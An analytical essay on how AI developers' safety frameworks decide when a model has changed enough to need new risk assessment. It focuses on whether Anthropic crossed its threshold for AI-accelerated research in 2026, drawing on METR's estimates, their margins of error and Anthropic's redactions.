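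When Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for a level of cyber capability in 2025, Google DeepMind judged that the model had not reached the level itself. The company planned to test more often and speed up its work on safeguards. These are sensible responses to an early warning because they are much less disruptive than withholding the model.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to a formal test of equivalence. Developers who sign it may skip some steps, including independent external evaluation, for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, a "safe reference model". The reference model has normally been through the Code's full risk assessment. The developer must also know enough about its design and safeguards to make the comparison, which usually rules out competitors' closed models.

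The new model must meet three conditions to qualify. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the model to cause the harm in question. The model must score no higher than the reference model on suitable lightweight benchmarks, within a "negligible margin of error". The developer must also know of no difference in the model's design, behaviour or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.

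The Code does not specify the size of the allowance for error. A new model that is exactly as capable as the reference model will score higher on any one benchmark about half the time. It would score no higher on all of five independent benchmarks only about 3% of the time, so few developers could use the exemption without the allowance. But if developers used their own statistical margin as the allowance, a shorter test would make the exemption easier to get. When both models answer the same questions and their results have a correlation of 0.5, the margin is ±6.9 points for 200 questions and ±13.9 points for 50. A stated equivalence margin would solve both problems.

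| Rule | Starting point | What calls for new work | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Last fully assessed model | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of later improvements | Quantity |
| Anthropic, Version 3.4 | All publicly analysed models | "Significantly more capable" | Judgement |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Earlier point in training | Twofold effective compute | Quantity |
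| OpenAI, 2025 | Existing model, for minor updates | Unexpectedly significant gain | Judgement |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Last evaluation | Sixfold effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning | Quantity |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Critical capability level | Score reaches an alert threshold | Procedure |
| EU Code, 2025 | Safe reference model | Higher scores, beyond a "negligible" error, or new grounds for concern | Procedure with some judgement |

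### Numbers or judgement

A numerical rule lets staff schedule tests in advance and lets outsiders check whether the developer has followed it. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. The breach was trivial, but anyone who knew the dates could have identified it. It would be much harder to show that a company had broken a promise to analyse "significantly more capable" models.

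Anthropic also found that the three-month deadline led its teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of thorough ones and better methods, so it extended the interval to six months. The original policy also required tests to leave a sixfold buffer in effective compute below the capability threshold. Anthropic admitted that its techniques couldn't predict a buffer with confidence, so the sixfold figure implied more precision than the tests could provide. In one field, it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

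Developers can also avoid crossing a numerical threshold. A company could stop training at 3.9 times the effective compute of its last assessed model, or improve the model in ways the measure doesn't capture. According to Lorica, Anthropic raised this concern about limits on pretraining, because they would give developers an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

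Judgement is harder to evade in this way because the people judging can consider anything, including a new skill that barely moves the average score. But they usually work for the company that wants to release the model. They may also judge after seeing the results, when it is easy to find reasons why a particular rise doesn't count.

The best arrangement is probably to require an assessment whenever a model crosses a numerical threshold, and to let judgement add assessments but never cancel them. Anthropic's fourfold rule worked much like this, since the responsible officer could order extra assessments but the policy gave no power to waive a required one. The officer could still order an assessment if a developer stayed just below the threshold to avoid one, and a developer couldn't get out of an assessment by explaining away a large rise. The threshold doesn't have to be exactly right,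 because an unnecessary assessment takes only some time and money. The case for a purely numerical rule is much weaker when crossing the threshold means cancelling a release.

The main weakness in Anthropic's version was timing. Anthropic promised to test models "routinely" but set no schedule for the preliminary check for a fourfold rise. It aimed to finish a full assessment within about a month of the model reaching that point, and a model can improve a good deal in that time.

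### Fixing the rule before the results

Before testing a model, a developer should record the reference model, the test version, the elicitation effort, the change threshold and the planned response. It can keep sensitive details in a secure register like the one Vaccaro and colleagues suggest. The developer can still revise these choices later, but the record makes any revision visible.

Developers sometimes have good reasons to revise a threshold. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic reworded its threshold for new weapons. Many models already met the old wording if it was read very literally. In June, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross the revised threshold. The old wording was poor and Anthropic had announced its intention, but the order of events still invites suspicion. A developer can reduce that suspicion by judging the next model under both wordings and publishing both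 conclusions.

OpenAI faced a similar situation in August. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after Astra neared the Critical cyber threshold. Two weeks later, OpenAI still placed Astra in the Critical category.

Anthropic publishes a record of changes with each version of its policy, and marked-up copies of most versions. However, it only has to publish a new version by the day that version takes effect, so it could change a definition on the day it releases a model. A safer rule would apply stricter revisions at once but would not apply revisions that loosen the threshold to models already in testing.

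Replacing a test can change a threshold even if the policy stays the same. Suppose a developer adopts a harder virology test, and its new model scores 58%, six points above the reference model's 52% on the old test. If the reference model scores only 45% on the new test, the real rise is 13 points. The developer therefore has to keep the reference model usable and run it on every new version of the test, with elicitation as thorough as the new model's.

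## A threshold inside the margin of error: Anthropic's rate of progress in 2026

Anthropic states most of its capability thresholds in words, but its threshold for automated AI research includes a number. The company treats research as dramatically accelerated if its models improve at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of AI. During 2026, several estimates of this speedup were close to 2, with margins of error wide enough that the true figure could be above or below 2.

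### Double the rate of progress

AI that speeds up AI research could bring every other dangerous capability sooner, which is why Anthropic set the threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways to meet it. Models could become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. Alternatively, progress could accelerate dramatically, which requires two conditions:

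1. Anthropic observes or expects double the rate of progress in overall capability. It must be double both the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations.
2. It is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff, computing power or general productivity, so that the trend would probably lead to further acceleration.

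Doubling the rate of progress doesn't mean doubling the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, a developer ordinarily uses three times as much computing power each year and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, for a 9-fold gain in effective compute. Double the rate means fitting two such years into one, and 9 × 9 is 81. If *r* is the ratio of the new rate to the old one,

yearly gain = 9^*r*.

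An 18-fold gain corresponds to only 1.3 times the ordinary rate of progress, although it sounds like a doubling of that rate. At 1.8 times the ordinary rate the gain is 52-fold, and at 2.2 times it is 126-fold.

### Fitting a line before and after a break

Anthropic measures its progress with AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. An analyst plots the scores of the company's best models against time and picks a date when the trend seems to change. The analyst then fits one line to the models before that date and another to the models after it, and divides the second slope by the first. A slope ratio of 2 means scores are rising twice as fast as before.

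Anthropic's slope ratio first became a pressing question with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic fitted a line to eight models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and found a slope of about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, or about five months of progress at that rate. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump, the slope ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.28.

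The choice of break can produce a range that wide even when the scores stay the same. Suppose the earlier trend held until the break and a straight line then ran up to Mythos Preview. If the break came six months before the model, the extra 5.8 points took half a year, and the slope ratio is about 1.9. The ratio is 2.7 if the break came three months before the model and 4.2 if it came seven weeks before.

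Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released after Mythos Preview, scored only 1.0 point above the earlier line, within the normal error. If AI had sped up all of Anthropic's research, one might expect Opus 4.7 to have exceeded the trend by more, though the comparison isn't quite fair because Opus is a smaller class of model than Mythos. Opus 4.7 also had no effect on the slope ratio, because it scored below Mythos Preview and the calculation uses only models that set a new record. The calculation therefore tends to favor models that scored high by luck. This selection affects the slopes on both sides of the break, but it matters more afterward, where there are fewer models.

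In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic accepted that the model's gains were above trend but attributed them to factors other than AI-accelerated research. It concluded that the model did not cross the threshold, "with less confidence than for any prior model". Since even the lowest slope ratio was close to 2, this conclusion depended more on the cause of the acceleration than on its size.

### What Anthropic published in August

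In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) adds that this was relative to how fast the work would go without AI.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the report, which it showed to METR. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. In the policy's example, a rate of 1.97 would give a 76-fold yearly gain instead of an 81-fold one.

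METR fairly suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2". Anthropic's public statement matched its best estimate, but readers would naturally have taken it to mean that the company was clearly below the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold.

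### METR's estimate in November

METR published that review on November 5, together with a larger study of whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, reviewing internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. The team took no payment from Anthropic but had free use of its models.

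METR's main analysis found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the error in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of which models to include, as Brinsa points out, and other assumptions. When METR varied those assumptions, including how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A different assumption about difficulty stretches some parts of the index's scale and changes both rates of increase.

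| Estimate | Ratio to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, after Mythos Preview | 1.86 to 4.28, depending on the break |
| METR's calculation from the private August report | 1.97 |
| METR's main analysis, November | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with all developers' models | 1.4 |

Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but it would not have been surprised by a rate near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Not everyone on the team agreed. METR based this judgement partly on evidence other than AECI, most of which it could not publish.

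METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, so it could include unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone are compatible with a single step up at Mythos Preview and no lasting change in pace. The newer internal models fit that account badly, and adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card to 1.9.

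A mixture of the two explanations is harder to exclude. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a commenter who redrew METR's graph with an AI model's help found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one matched the points quite well. This informal exercise shows an ambiguity in the threshold. If the jump was 5.8 points and came in late February, the year from October 2025 brought roughly 1.8 times the earlier yearly gain, although the slope after the jump was only 1.63 times the earlier one. A developer should use the yearly gain to measure how much capability has increased and the later slope to predict what will come next.

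Analysts can reduce their own influence on the result by comparing several kinds of trend. When Epoch AI tested for acceleration in AI progress generally, it fitted seven, including a straight line, smooth curves and a line with one break. It included the break only if the fit improved enough, by a statistical criterion, to justify the extra complexity. Anthropic could commit to a similar procedure before its next model, so that nobody could choose the break after seeing the score.

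### What "double" was compared with

Whether the ratio reaches 2 depends on the rate in the denominator. Anthropic's policy names two such rates, one of which is the fastest extended progress the company has seen without significant help from AI. METR used Anthropic's record from March 2024 to October 2025. Brinsa notes that this was a relatively slow period, which could make the later rise look larger. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the gap could arise because the figures for Anthropic's earlier progress were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

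The industry's recent history supports the concern about the baseline. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around when developers began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason. Nobody attributes that near-doubling to AI doing the research, since the models at the time were too weak. If Anthropic took the industry's pace after April 2024 as the fastest progress possible without AI's help, its own progress would have to be much faster to count as double.

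The blogger nostalgebraist uses the same history to offer a rival explanation for METR's finding, in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), an ongoing page of short posts. The 2024 acceleration was mostly OpenAI's. Anthropic's scores show no similar acceleration until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the industry's best scores should now be rising about four times as fast as before 2024, but they aren't. Each company sped up only once, so nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's acceleration can't simply be the gain from reasoning training, arriving about a year late.

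METR's findings partly agree with this. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but by October 2026 it attributed most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. So reasoning training may have started the acceleration and AI assistance may have kept it going. Outsiders can't test this account against nostalgebraist's because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80% figure, which METR called substantially uncertain.

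The other denominator is the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, which makes the threshold harder to reach. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration in METR's ratio of 1.9, the other 20% adds 0.18, so progress without AI would have run at 1.18 times the old rate. The current rate is then only 1.6 times the rate without AI. With the same 80% share, METR's ratio would have to reach about 2.7 for AI to have doubled the rate of progress. On this reading, Anthropic had a reasonable case in August that it was still below the threshold, even if its scores were rising twice as fast as before. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares current progress with the earlier sustained rate and concludes that the company has already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the study. The policy's wording allows either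 conclusion.

Neither denominator is an anchor in the medical sense, because both come from earlier progress on the same kind of measure. The policy doesn't explain why a ratio of 2 is dangerous and 1.5 isn't. The time needed to prepare safeguards might serve as an outside anchor. Suppose developers receive a warning when a model is one year from a dangerous capability at the ordinary rate of progress, and safeguards take nine months to build. At the ordinary rate, the safeguards are ready three months early. At 1.33 times that rate they are ready just in time, and at double the rate they are three months late. With these invented figures, the change threshold should be 1.33. If safeguards took four months, it would be 3.

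### Telling 1.8 from 2.2

METR's interval from 1.5 to 2.8 implies a standard error of about 17% in the ratio, calculated on a log scale because the interval extends further above the estimate than below it. If the true ratio were 1.8 or 2.2, an analysis this precise would put the estimate on the wrong side of 2 about a quarter of the time. Telling those two ratios apart, with a 5% chance of mistaking one for the other and a 20% chance of the reverse, would require a standard error roughly half as large.

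Anthropic could get the precision it needs by waiting. A longer period makes the estimated slope more precise because it includes more models and spreads them over more time. If models keep arriving at the same pace, Anthropic would need about nineteen months of data after the break instead of twelve. In those extra seven months, a company improving at double speed would make as much progress as it used to make in fourteen. Nineteen months is also optimistic, because it ignores the error in the earlier slope, which new models can't reduce, and the spread from 1.1 to 2.9 across analysis choices.

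An observed doubling is therefore a poor trigger for safeguards that a company needs promptly, because by the time anyone could confirm it, the models that worried the company would be well behind its latest ones.

### What staff surveys can add

Anthropic has also asked its staff how much AI helps them. Its February 2026 Risk Report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6, argued that the risk from automated research was very low and cited a survey of how staff used the model as evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk. It criticised the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6.

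METR's objection also applies to self-reports in general, because people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds up their own work. In a trial METR ran in early 2025, software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. The tools have improved since then, and METR believes developers now gain more from them, but later data is hard to interpret because people are reluctant to work without AI.

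By October 2026, staff in informal Slack polls said on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A 12-fold gain in personal speed is also different from a 12-fold gain in progress, as Cotra explains with a simple model. Computing power and better algorithms both contribute to progress. In the policy's example, if computing power still grows threefold, an 81-fold total gain requires a 27-fold gain from algorithms. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, algorithms have to improve three times as fast as before. Cotra's own estimate is 2.5 to 3 times.

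Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so that

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments).

To triple the rate with the same computing power, researchers would have to do nine times as much work. Cotra raises the figure to about 10 because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

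The staff's estimate of 12 is close to this, but we can't tell from it whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. In the simplest version of the model, without the adjustment for harder ideas, multiplying effective labour by 12 makes overall progress 2.2 times as fast. If the true figure is half that, progress is only 1.7 times as fast. A better survey could narrow the range, but it would still need an independent check, such as timing staff on tasks they do with and without the internal model.

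### What a rule based on error costs would have advised

Anthropic's August estimate was near 2, with a wide margin of error, and Anthropic had reasons to think it was too high. The rule that weighs false alarms against misses is to respond when the probability of having crossed the threshold exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*), where *F* is the loss from a false alarm and *M* the loss from a miss. No one has published the error in the August estimate, so the figures below use the standard error from METR's November analysis. They also give no weight to earlier beliefs.

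| Best estimate in August | Probability that the true ratio was at least 2 | Respond if a miss is worse than a false alarm by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 1.97 | 46% | 1.2 |
| 1.8 | 25% | 3 |
| 1.6 | 8% | 11 |

Anthropic's belief that its estimate was too high might justify using the second row, or even the third. The probability also falls if the acceleration had some other cause, because it would then be less likely to feed on itself. If there is a 50% chance of another cause, the 46% in the first row becomes 23%, and a response is worthwhile if a miss is more than 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm.

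The harm from a false alarm would have depended on Anthropic's response. For models past this threshold, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, complete logs of its AI development with AI systems checking them for problems, more systematic alignment tests, stronger internal attacks on its own safeguards, and outside review of its Risk Reports. These measures take money and skilled staff, but none requires the company to stop training or withdraw a model. Most of the work would still be useful later even if the alarm were false. A miss would delay that work while models were improving unusually fast. Treating a miss as at least 3 times as bad as a false alarm seems easy to defend, and 11 times is arguable.

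If Anthropic had followed the rule, it would therefore probably have announced in August that it might have crossed the threshold, and begun or sped up those measures. The rule would not have justified halting training, which has much greater downsides and would need a higher probability of danger. METR's view that the existing models posed little catastrophic risk is another reason against a drastic response, but it matters less for the less drastic measures, which are meant to prepare for later models.

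Anthropic took this kind of precaution with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. In August 2026 it privately considered a factor above 2 plausible, but publicly reported that the factor had not reached 2. One reason for the difference may be that the policy requires the company to determine that a threshold has been met, and a best estimate slightly below 2 doesn't establish that. A company that declared every plausible crossing would also raise more false alarms. Publishing the estimate with its range would address both problems by letting readers see how close it is to the threshold.

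### The redactions

Readers of METR's study face a similar problem. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists some of what METR saw but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

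Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This explanation has some merit, because if AI is accelerating research dangerously, publishing how to accelerate it could make the danger worse. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. Anthropic also gave METR more access than METR had expected and let it disclose where the redactions mattered.

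But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and readers can't tell which ones are necessary for safety. METR's independence provides some reassurance, but it has limits. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict checked the member's work. METR also admitted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should want to see the full report. A government body that read it in confidence could check the 80% figure without giving competitors the details.

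### Meeting the threshold on expectation

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. According to Cotra, Anthropic stated at the start of the month in its S-1, the document a US company files before such a sale, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, five days after METR's study, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The company based this on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

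The policy allows this because it covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. It was also sensible, since METR's best estimate from the AECI scores was still 1.9, and seven more months of data might not have settled whether the true ratio was above 2. But the policy also covered expected doublings in August, when Anthropic's public statement described only how fast its research was going at the time. About three months passed between that statement and the amended filing, which at double speed would be six months of progress at the old rate.

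An expectation is even harder for outsiders to check than a slope. Anthropic showed METR forecasts of a future model's results but did not let METR publish them. It could instead file each forecast with an outside body before training begins, including the index score it expects and the score that would count as double the earlier rate, and publish both scores once the model is finished. If its forecasts proved accurate over several models, outsiders would have good reason to trust the next forecast.
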